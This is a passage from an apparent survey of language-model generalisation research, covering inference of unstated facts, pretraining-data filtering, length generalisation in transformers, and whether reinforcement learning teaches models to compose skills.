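Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed that a model can sometimes infer a fact that no training document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five cities identified only by codes, such as "City 50337" for Paris. The distance from Sydney places City 50337 on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance narrows this to the points where two circles cross, and a third usually identifies the location. The researchers added noise to the distances and left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres, so that the model could not simply match a recorded distance or copy a nearby city's location.

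The training data contained about 5,000 examples for each hidden city and no questions about its identity. When asked which city the name stood for, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning. They could also use this knowledge to pick a typical food of the hidden city from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, giving the correct choice an average probability of 57%.

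Treutlein and colleagues tried four other tasks. In one, the model learned to predict the outputs of 19 simple functions with random names, such as x + 14, from individual examples. Afterwards it could often write a definition of the function, and it could also compute inputs from outputs. In another, it trained only on the results of coin flips. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips at 90% confidence. The probabilities that the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models gave to the two answers identified the coin they had trained on in 22 of 24 cases.

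The models were less reliable on harder tasks. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline but poorly overall. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested.

In these experiments, fine-tuning worked better than putting examples in the prompt. With up to 200 examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities. A model could easily reverse a single fact given in its prompt, but identifying a city this way meant combining many noisy numbers at once. Fine-tuning could combine them gradually over thousands of examples.

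### Why some inferences work

Training rewards the inference in the city task but not in the reversal task. A model that treats City 50337 as Paris can use what it has already learned about Paris to predict thousands of distances, which reduces its error throughout the training data. Having learned who composed Abyssal Melodies does not help a model predict a sentence that begins with the composer's name. Likewise, connecting Russ with Hay's birthplace does not help it predict that Russ is married to Hay. Grammar is like the city task, since what a model learns from "a few days" helps it predict many other phrases.

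Existing knowledge matters too. The model had learned about Paris in pretraining and only had to attach a new name to it, whereas Russ, Hay and Showing were new. Treutlein and colleagues similarly say that the model succeeded at inverting functions because pretraining had already taught it to invert simple ones. The model was weaker at combining newly learned functions. It beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when it had to apply one function to the output of another, and by 20 points on addition and subtraction, even though the fine-tuning data included such combinations of other functions.

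Rewards during training cannot fully explain Llama's success, because nothing in the fine-tuning data rewarded it for connecting Nadia with the creator of Scala. Balesni and colleagues were surprised by this success and did not explain it. Perhaps the pretraining text mentions Scala in so many ways that the model can use it both as an answer and as a name to look up.

Models can also infer which sources in their training data are reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which later training data agreed with some sources and contradicted others. The models then absorbed more of what the reliable sources said.

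Most of these experiments on facts used models from 2023 and 2024, so their exact scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The contrast between the tasks is more informative, because the same generation of models failed to reverse a simple sentence but could identify a city from noisy distances.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

AI developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous information, for instance about biological weapons, by filtering it out of the pretraining data. But related documents remain, and a model that can recognise Paris from its distances to other cities might also reconstruct what the filter removed. Treutlein and colleagues raised this concern, though they thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this because real cases would require much more complex inferences. Ordinary training data also contains far more irrelevant text than their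 specially designed datasets.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested such filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data for some of them. The filtered models did much worse on questions about this material but showed no loss in unrelated abilities, so they had not reconstructed most of the missing knowledge from the remaining text.

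The gap also held up well under further training. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, the models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. A filtered model has to learn the material from scratch, whereas those methods usually try to suppress knowledge the model already has, which a little fine-tuning can often bring back.

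Filtering offered much less protection when the prompt contained the missing information, because the models could use it without having learned it in training, much as GPT-4 could reverse a fact given in its prompt. A search tool connected to a filtered model could supply the information in the same way, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. Their models were also far smaller than the leading ones. A more capable model might infer more from the same remaining text, as GPT-4 inferred more than GPT-3.5 about the hidden cities.

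## Does reasoning step by step carry a model to longer problems?

A model that adds ten-digit numbers correctly may still fail at twenty digits, even though the longer sum involves no new operation. Adding by hand means working through the columns from right to left. Each column has two digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, and a modest set of ten-digit sums will contain all of them. For a longer sum, the model must repeat this step more times than it did in training, find the matching digits in a longer line and sometimes pass a carry through more columns, as when the carry in 381 + 619 = 1,000 runs through every column.

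Generalising to longer problems is a separate test from generalising to new combinations. For example, the meta-trained network that solved SCAN's "jump" test failed on SCAN's longer sequences. Writing out steps reduces the data a model needs for new combinations, and it lets the model work on one column of an arithmetic problem at a time. It may not solve the length problem, though, because the written solution to a longer problem is itself longer than anything in training.

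### Multiplication in 2023 and now

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The fine-tuned model failed on numbers larger than those in its training data, even when the training examples included the written working.

To explain this, they drew each calculation as a graph, with a node for every intermediate value and arrows from the values it depends on. Fragments of these graphs had appeared in training more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. They concluded that models match fragments they have seen instead of learning a general procedure. They also argued that errors build up. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong and no error is ever corrected, a model completes 100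 steps correctly 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never.

Current models do far better. In *Sketchpad* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 of 220 problems correctly, on sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Its three errors were on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits. This result shows that language models can do long arithmetic, but not that the model extrapolated beyond the lengths it was trained on, because outsiders do not know how long the sums in its training data were.

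*AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that three slightly older models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, added less accurately as numbers got longer. Errors in carrying or in lining up the digits accounted for 63%, 88% and 92% of their mistakes respectively. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compared models of different sizes in the Qwen2.5 family. The small ones were clearly better at multiplications that appear in ordinary text than at others, which suggests that they relied on memory. The larger ones were more often wrong by a multiple of ten, as a person might be after a slip in long multiplication. The idea that models match remembered fragments may therefore describe small models better than large ones.

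### Which tasks extend to any length?

On some tasks, even small transformers trained from scratch extend easily to longer problems. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) looked for what these tasks have in common, using a restricted programming language called RASP-L. Each line of a RASP-L program describes something a single transformer layer can do. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions in the input or move to a neighbouring one, but it cannot do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

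Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer, with fixed weights, can perform the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes how.
- The training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works on the training lengths but fails on longer ones.

Counting meets all three. Given "2 5 >", the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then an end marker. To choose each token, it can do the following:

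1. Find the most recent start marker and read the two numbers after it, a and b.
2. Look at the latest token. If it is ">", write a. If it is b, write the end marker.
3. Otherwise, write the number that follows the latest one.

The procedure never uses the length of the count, so it works as well for a hundred numbers as for four. Transformers trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect at 100. The training data contained numbers from the whole range used in the test, so only the length was new. But when every training count had the same length, the models did not generalise at all. A rule such as "stop after 50 numbers" would fit that data as well as the procedure does.

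Ordinary addition does not have a short program of this kind. To write 54 + 37 = 91, a model has to produce the 9 first, but the 9 depends on the carry from 4 + 7. In a longer sum, the first digit can depend on every column. The model also has to match the digits in each column. The 5 and the 3 are three tokens apart here, but the leading digits of two ten-digit numbers are 11 apart, so a rule based on distance fails when the length changes. These difficulties correspond to the carry and alignment errors in *AI-rithmetic*. On sums five or more tokens longer than those in training, the transformers did no better than chance.

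Zhou and colleagues then put a letter before each digit and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 became "a5b4 + a3b7" and the answer became "b1a9". With this format, the model can find matching digits by searching for the same letter, and it can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. Most models trained on sums of more than 40 digits scored perfectly on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. With the letters but the usual digit order, models failed on these sums until the training data included many more long carries. The extension from 40 to 50 digits is modest, though, and the letters mark which digits to match, which the model would otherwise have to work out.

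Written steps help for the same reason, if each step is easy for a transformer. Deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s requires an update at each 1, and a transformer cannot do this in a single pass for strings of arbitrary length. When the models wrote "odd" or "even" after each 1, again with letters to mark positions, every model trained on strings of up to 40 digits was perfect at 50. But written steps can also make results worse. Transformers learned to find the most frequent symbol in a list and could do so for much longer lists than those they were trained on, but their final answers were worse when they first wrote out steps that involved sorting.

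### From a conjecture to a theorem

The conjecture has a gap, because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a precisely defined language, C-RASP, to close it. C-RASP programs count the positions that meet some condition, then add, subtract or compare the counts. They can check whether a string has more a's than b's by comparing two counts, but they cannot check whether the number of a's is odd.

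If a task has a C-RASP program, an idealised learner trained on every input up to length n/2 will provably give correct answers for all lengths up to n, once n is large enough. This learner fits its training inputs perfectly and prefers transformers that are simple in a defined sense. Only finitely many procedures are simple enough to be candidates, and each fails at some length if it is incorrect, so training on longer inputs eventually rules out all the incorrect ones.

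Huang and colleagues also proved that adding numbers of any length and copying arbitrary strings fall outside the class of tasks their theorem covers. Suppose a transformer has to check whether the two halves of a string are identical. If each half has N binary digits, checking the second half requires all N bits of information about the first. A transformer of the kind the theorem covers can pass only an amount of information proportional to log N from one half to the other. Doubling N doubles the information required but adds only a constant to what the transformer can pass on, so the task becomes impossible at some length.

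The theory predicted the experimental results well. The researchers trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Seventeen of the tasks were languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, like the odd-or-even task with zeros and ones. The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 of these and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers generalised to the longer strings on the 13 tasks but failed on the other four, including the very simple task of deciding whether the last symbol other than "e" is a "b".

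*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account so far, but notes that no general method can compute how long the training inputs must be. The theorem also assumes perfect learning. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) casts doubt on the idea that a task is easy to learn if a short program can solve it, because a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations together.

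The theory concerns transformers, and other architectures can have different limits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a cellular automaton, a network in which every cell of a grid repeatedly applies the same local rule. Trained on numbers of two to six binary digits, this 321-weight network multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without error in the tests. A model can therefore learn a procedure for very long problems from short examples if its architecture suits the task.

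### A "brittle mirage"?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion about written steps. They built DataAlchemy, a system that generates strings of letters and operations on them, and trained models from scratch on its output. Operation F1 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. Given APPL followed by F1 and F2, the model writes the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN.

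The models got 100% of the steps and answers right on chains seen in training, 0.01% on a new chain of familiar operations, and none on chains with an unseen operation. The table lists the intermediate steps and final answers separately.

| Chains in training | Chain in test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
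| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the models applied F1 and F2 in the order they had learned. Their intermediate strings were wrong, but their answers were right because F1 and F2 give the same result in either order. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the steps before it are correct.

Zhao and colleagues found that models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to reach four. Models trained on problems with a single number of reasoning steps failed on problems with a different number. Inserting a meaningless token into the question also lowered accuracy. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

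The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the training data was extremely uniform. In the second row of the table, the only training chain that starts with F1 continues with F2. A model can fit the data perfectly by always following F1 with F2, and Zhao and colleagues report that their models fell back on this familiar chain. Their models saw only three chains in training, while Ramesh and colleagues' step-by-step transformers needed dozens to generalise. Training on strings of one length also breaks the third condition of the RASP-L conjecture, and it prevented generalisation even in the easy counting task. Zhao and colleagues' models adapted quickly when examples of the new chain made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

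Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem, which says that with high probability

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

Here B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test cases never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. The theorem is then consistent with any result from perfect success to complete failure, so it cannot explain why the models failed on new chains.

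Another objection is that results from tiny models trained on artificial strings may not apply to large ones. In response, the revised paper tests models of 62,000 to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, as well as Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B fine-tuned on DataAlchemy's data. All showed similar trends, which is good evidence that size alone does not solve the problem. But the larger models learned the new operations from the same narrow data, so these tests don't show how they would do after training on many kinds of multi-step problems. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their strings may not capture the richness of natural language.

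### When errors grow

Whether longer reasoning works also depends on what happens to small errors. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) works this out for a simplified model. Each task is to estimate D hidden numbers from L noisy examples. The training data shows the first K steps of gradient descent, which here starts from an estimate of zero and improves it a little at a time. A one-layer attention model learns to predict each step from the previous one. At test time, the model runs for more than K steps, predicting each new step from its own previous output.

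The theory gives an exact condition for success. The model has D² numbers to learn. The first step of each task always starts from zero, so it reveals nothing about how to use the current estimate. Each later step supplies D equations. With M tasks and at least D examples in each, the model therefore needs

M(K − 1) > D

If D is 100, training on just over 100 tasks with two steps each, or just over 25 tasks with five steps each, is enough for the model to reproduce gradient descent for more steps than it was trained on. If each task has only L examples, where L is less than D, the number of tasks needed rises by a factor of D/L, so halving the examples per task from 100 to 50 doubles the number of tasks.

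Below this threshold, the error can grow in two ways. Along any one direction, the model's estimate z changes at each step according to

new z = r × old z + c

where c is the same at every step. If r is 1, errors accumulate, and z reaches 50c after 50 steps. If r is 1.1, each step also amplifies earlier errors, and z reaches about 1,164c. In a third case, the examples never push the estimate in a faulty direction, so the error stays bounded.

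More training steps can at first make long runs worse. When each task has few examples, a model with very little training adds nearly the same amount every time, so its errors only add up. With somewhat more training, it begins to use its current estimate, but incorrectly, and errors multiply. With enough training, it learns the correct update. Takanami and Pehlevan found the same rise and fall in error in attention models with fewer simplifications. These models pass on lists of numbers rather than written text, so the thresholds do not carry over to language models. But the theory shows that a model can learn a reliable step from short runs, which the argument from a fixed error rate per step leaves out.

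### Programs that call a model

Another approach keeps each call to the model short, however long the whole problem is. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies this approach in harnesses, the software that controls what goes into a model's prompt and what happens to its output. Many harnesses put the whole history of a task into one growing prompt. In a Recursive Language Model, the long text stays outside the prompt, and the model writes a program that cuts it into pieces, calls a model on each piece and combines the results. For example, to count how many of 10,000 questions ask about a place, the program can send them to a model in small batches and add up the counts. For a longer list, the program makes more calls of much the same kind.

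The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the Recursive Language Model harness, scores on the long versions closely followed scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often scored higher in training, but its scores on the long versions did not rise as much. With another harness that also allowed delegation, the model learned to read a fixed part of the data or write out long lists by hand, which works only when the input is short.

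Zhang and colleagues explain the success by saying that each call is "locally in-distribution" even if the whole task is new. They use the phrase loosely, for any prompt the model can reliably handle, whether or not it resembles the training data, so the explanation is partly circular. Their more direct evidence is that accuracy on the small pieces was similarly high in training and in the longer tests.

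The program also has to divide the problem sensibly, and this skill transferred less well. After training on the short tasks, the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose only from 46.1 to 48.5 on eight other long benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 use separate sample data to work out how to divide each benchmark's tasks. Training the model on artificial tasks that called for the same strategies brought the average to 58.5. The model was therefore applying strategies it had practised, though to new material.

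The trained model also attempted four tasks in a row, each of which unlocked the next. It solved such tasks 97.5% of the time individually, so it would complete all four about 90% of the time if successes were independent. In a single run, it did so only 55.2% of the time. A prompt suggesting that it hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47.2%, but training on examples of such handovers raised it to 77.5%. The same training lowered the score of the original Qwen model, which was much less reliable on the individual tasks, from 19.3% to 9.9%.

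## Does reinforcement learning teach new combinations of skills?

The Qwen model that split long tasks into small calls learned this through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, but researchers disagree about what it adds to a model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that it makes a model more likely to give correct answers that it could already reach. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that it can teach a model to combine old skills into new ones.

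In the usual method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program scores each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. If 2 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.125, so the correct ones are 0.875 above it and the wrong ones 0.125 below. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore has to start from problems the model solves at least occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether practice on those problems can lead the model to solve ones it practically never solved before.

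### What hundreds of attempts can reveal

A low score on a single attempt may mean that a model lacks a skill or that it rarely uses one it has. Yue and colleagues tried to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 72% in 128 attempts and more than 99.99% in 1,024. If the chance per attempt is one in 100,000, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is about 1%. Allowing many attempts (a large k) therefore separates problems the model rarely solves from those that are practically out of its reach.

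Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% of the problems and the base model solves 5%. With 128 attempts, the base model solves 99.9% at least once, while the trained model still solves 60%. If training had instead taught a new skill, the trained model would stay ahead on the problems that need that skill, even with many attempts.

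Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

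Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one chain of thought was correct. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. They also found that the base model already assigned a fairly high probability to the answers a trained model gave to two competition problems.

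By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning raised the pass@k curve at every k. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that the smaller model had learned new ways of reasoning. Their conclusion about reinforcement learning concerns the methods and training runs of the time, and they left open whether much more of it would change the result.

Yuan and colleagues object that these benchmarks left little for reinforcement learning to teach. The base models could already solve many of the problems within a few hundred attempts, perhaps because their pretraining text contained similar ones. A fair test would need problems that the base model almost never solves but whose component skills it is known to have learned.

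### Rewarding pairs of invented functions

Yuan and colleagues built such a test for Llama 3.1 8B using 25 string functions with meaningless names. For instance, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters and func_15 puts each character in brackets, so applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives "«a»«b»". The experiment had three stages:

1. The model worked through problems with a single function while its definition was in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples. It now had to remember what each name meant.
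2. They split the functions into two sets and used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions from the first set. The model saw only names such as func_15(func_16(x)), and its reward depended only on the final string.
3. They tested the model on functions from the second set, in chains of up to eight.

Accuracy on chains of three functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to about 15%. The rewarded problems contained neither these functions nor chains of these lengths, so the test required both recombination and extrapolation.

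A second version of the model received rewards only for problems with one function. It got about 90% of these right, but less than 25% of problems that combined two functions and close to zero on longer chains. If it had applied each function in a pair independently with 90% accuracy, it would have got 81% of the pairs right, so knowing the individual functions was not enough to combine them reliably.

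The kinds of mistakes also changed. On chains of three, the models without rewarded practice on pairs mostly ignored all but one function or misread the order of the chain. The model that had this practice never ignored the chain, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, a form of next-token training, on the same two-function problems. They repeatedly had the model answer the problems and fine-tuned it on its own correct answers. This improved accuracy on chains of three functions by less than 1 percentage point. Part of the reason may be that rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answers, whereas reinforcement learning also trains the model against them. Next-token training can still teach composition in other settings. Ramesh and colleagues' transformers learned to chain functions that way from a few dozen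 chains, and fine-tuning on examples by GPT-4 improved Llama 2's ability to combine skills in Skill-Mix.

The pass@k results depended on difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the gap between the trained model and its starting point shrank as the number of attempts, k, increased, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On problems that chained five functions, the gap widened from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could hide this widening gap.

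Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, found the same contrast in a transformer pretrained on chains of simple symbol rewrites. When they then rewarded it only for correct final answers, it learned to solve held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped early on but then levelled off. Because they knew all of the pretraining data, they could rule out the possibility that the solutions had been in some unseen part of it.

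Such results are still compatible with a form of amplification. Suppose a model gets each step of a five-step chain right 10% of the time. It then completes the chain with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so 1,024 attempts would almost never include a success. If training raises the 10% to 70%, the model completes 17% of such chains at the first attempt. The model could already do each step some of the time before training, so whether it has learned something new depends partly on whether one counts steps or whole solutions.

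### From strings to number puzzles

The ability to combine functions also carried over to a different task, Countdown, in which a model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, using each of the given numbers once. For example, it can reach 99 from 95, 14 and 18 by calculating 95 + 18 − 14. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basics of both tasks but used reinforcement learning only on the string task. The table shows the model's accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers.

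| Reinforcement learning on strings | Accuracy on Countdown |
|---|---|
| none | about 17% |
| single functions | about 20% |
| single functions and pairs | 35% |

With four numbers, the last model scored about 6% and the others close to zero. A model trained to combine string functions that had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. Llama's pretraining data surely included arithmetic, so that model may have lacked familiarity with the puzzle more than the ability to add and subtract.

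In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models only on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers, then tested them on puzzles with more numbers. The table gives the pass@32 results.

| Model size | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 100% | 94% | 68% | 41% |
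| 3 billion | 100% | 95% | 68% | 45% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 98% | 75% | 45% |

Larger puzzles test extrapolation, so to test recombination at a familiar size, Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with all four-number extensions of that form. The model still learned to use these forms during training, first with three numbers and then with four. Before training, it could write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. In some sense it had the pattern but had not learned when to apply it. Park and colleagues consider their results compatible with both sides of the dispute.

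They also found that the arrangement of the parts matters. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 through 8/(3 − 8/3). To write this from left to right, a model has to start dividing 8 before it has worked out that the divisor is 1/3. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's four-number solutions with this shape, where one number is divided by a three-number expression, 61% were correct. The figure was 77% when the three-number expression came first and 88% when each side of the division had two numbers. Two problems can therefore involve the same number of operations but differ a lot in how hard they are to compose.

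### When only the parts earn a reward

*OMEGA* (2025) reports much weaker transfer on mathematics problems. The experiments used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of skills, but no training problem needed both. The trained models often scored above 69% on the individual skills, yet almost always failed to generalise to problems that required both. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

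Yuan and colleagues attribute the first of these failures to the training problems, which never rewarded combining skills. Their model failed in the same way after training on single functions. *Composition-RL* (2026) supports this explanation. It joined mathematics problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first supplied a number needed in the second. Adding these pairs to reinforcement learning raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

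*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* compares copies of Qwen3 4B trained on single-operation tasks with copies trained on composed tasks. Both kinds of copy had the same number of training steps and were tested on larger problems. A single-operation task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

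Training on single operations brought only slight gains on composed tasks that repeated one operation, and little or none on those that mixed insertions with deletions. Training on composed tasks improved performance on both composed tasks and single operations. The same asymmetry appeared for mixed operations in Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It was largest for tasks that split into branches whose results the model had to merge. A small trial with requests for software tools also showed the asymmetry, but composed training helped only modestly on tasks that needed a skill missing from training.

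The researchers explain the asymmetry with a bound on the chance of failing a composed task:

chance of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the average error on the single operations used in training. C is the largest ratio, across all situations a model can face in a composed task, of the expected number of times a situation arises per task to its share of the single-operation training. C is at least the number of steps, so with 30 steps and an error of 1%, the bound is at least 30%. If some situation is half as common in training as it is among the steps of the composed tasks, C is at least 60 and the bound rises to at least 60%. A list that has already been changed several times may be such a situation.

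Transfer from composed tasks to single operations is easier because every composed task starts with a single operation. If a model cannot recover from a wrong first step, it fails the whole task at least as often as it fails the first step. The bound describes the worst case, so it explains why practising single operations does not guarantee success on composed tasks, but it does not predict how badly a given model will do.

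### What the earlier training has to supply

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) varied what the model had learned before reinforcement learning, whereas the studies so far mostly varied the rewarded problems. They wrote biographies of invented people and asked questions that combined facts learned in training with facts given in the prompt. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The model might read the editor's name in the prompt and recall the partner and their occupation from its training.

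They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model either on such mixed questions or on questions that each used only one source. The table shows accuracy on mixed questions after fine-tuning alone.

| Fine-tuning data | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences of familiar relations | Relations absent from training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions with one source | 35% | 28% | 24% |
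| mixed questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 12,800 mixed questions. The model already trained on each source separately nearly doubled its scores in all three columns. Models trained on only one source did not generalise well. Models first fine-tuned on a few mixed questions, enough to give them similar starting scores, barely improved.

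In a pass@k comparison with up to 512 attempts, the model that had practised both sources separately before reinforcement learning stayed clearly ahead of its pre-reinforcement-learning version. For a model first fine-tuned on mixed questions, the gap had closed by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new skills only if the model has first mastered the atomic skills. But their "atomic" questions already required chains of two to five facts, so the model had practised chaining before it received any reward. It still had to learn to switch between sources within a chain.

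In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied solution methods as well as composition. Their problems used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping round to 0 after 10, with invented symbols in place of the numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations and others for an unknown starting number. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to work forwards, backwards or in a randomly chosen direction, then used reinforcement learning on longer problems.

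During reinforcement learning, the model that knew both methods quickly learned which one suited each kind of problem, and its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. This shows that a model can improve substantially by choosing better among methods it already has. The model that could only work forwards never found the backward method. Its accuracy on problems with an unknown starting number was 10.7% before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after, which is consistent with the near-zero scores on new strategies in OMEGA.

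Krishnamurthy and colleagues then joined several problems into one, with the answer to each part feeding into the next. One version of the model had seen two-part problems during fine-tuning, and another had seen only single problems with two to five operations. Both then underwent reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part problems improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, although it had learned to solve the individual parts.

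### One reading of the evidence

The table sets these designs side by side.

| Study | Learned beforehand | Rewarded | Held out for testing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 25 single string functions | pairs of functions | longer chains of other functions | 30% on chains of three, 15% on chains of four |
| Yuan and colleagues | the same | single functions | the same | near zero |
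| *OMEGA* | general pretraining | mathematical skills in isolation | problems that need two skills | little transfer |
| Park and colleagues | general pretraining | puzzles with three or four numbers | larger puzzles, one family of expressions | success on many larger puzzles and on the missing family |
| Cheng and colleagues | questions from memory and from the prompt, separately | mixed questions | new sequences, unseen relations | scores nearly doubled |
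| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | ordinary and two-part problems | problems with three to five parts | new problems of the rewarded kind | large gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | ordinary problems only | the same | the same | no gain |
| *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* | general pretraining | single operations | sequences of operations | little or no reliable gain |

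Most of the results in the table fit the idea that a model needs both the component skills and some practice in combining them. Models rewarded only on the component skills failed to combine them. Practice in combining did not make up for a missing skill, as in the Countdown test without the basics or the biographies with only one source. The practice did not have to include the combination being tested, since Park and colleagues' model recovered a whole family of expressions that it had never practised.

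However, the last model that Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained learned nothing, even though it had already learned the parts and all its rewarded problems required composition. This is probably because practice only helps if the model sometimes succeeds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used groups of eight answers, so if a model solves a three-part problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of its groups contain a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues used groups of 16 on problems with two functions. A model that solves one such problem in ten would have at least one correct answer in 81% of its groups. If this explanation is right, two-part examples in fine-tuning helped because they enabled the model to solve the longer problems some of the time.

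The reading also leaves out how the models practised. Cheng and colleagues' model that trained directly on mixed questions had plenty of practice in composing skills, but it practised by imitating worked solutions, and it scored only 18% on unseen relations. A model that already had the separate skills scored more than twice as high on unseen relations after reinforcement learning on the same mixed questions as it did after further fine-tuning on them.

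### Where two of the studies still conflict

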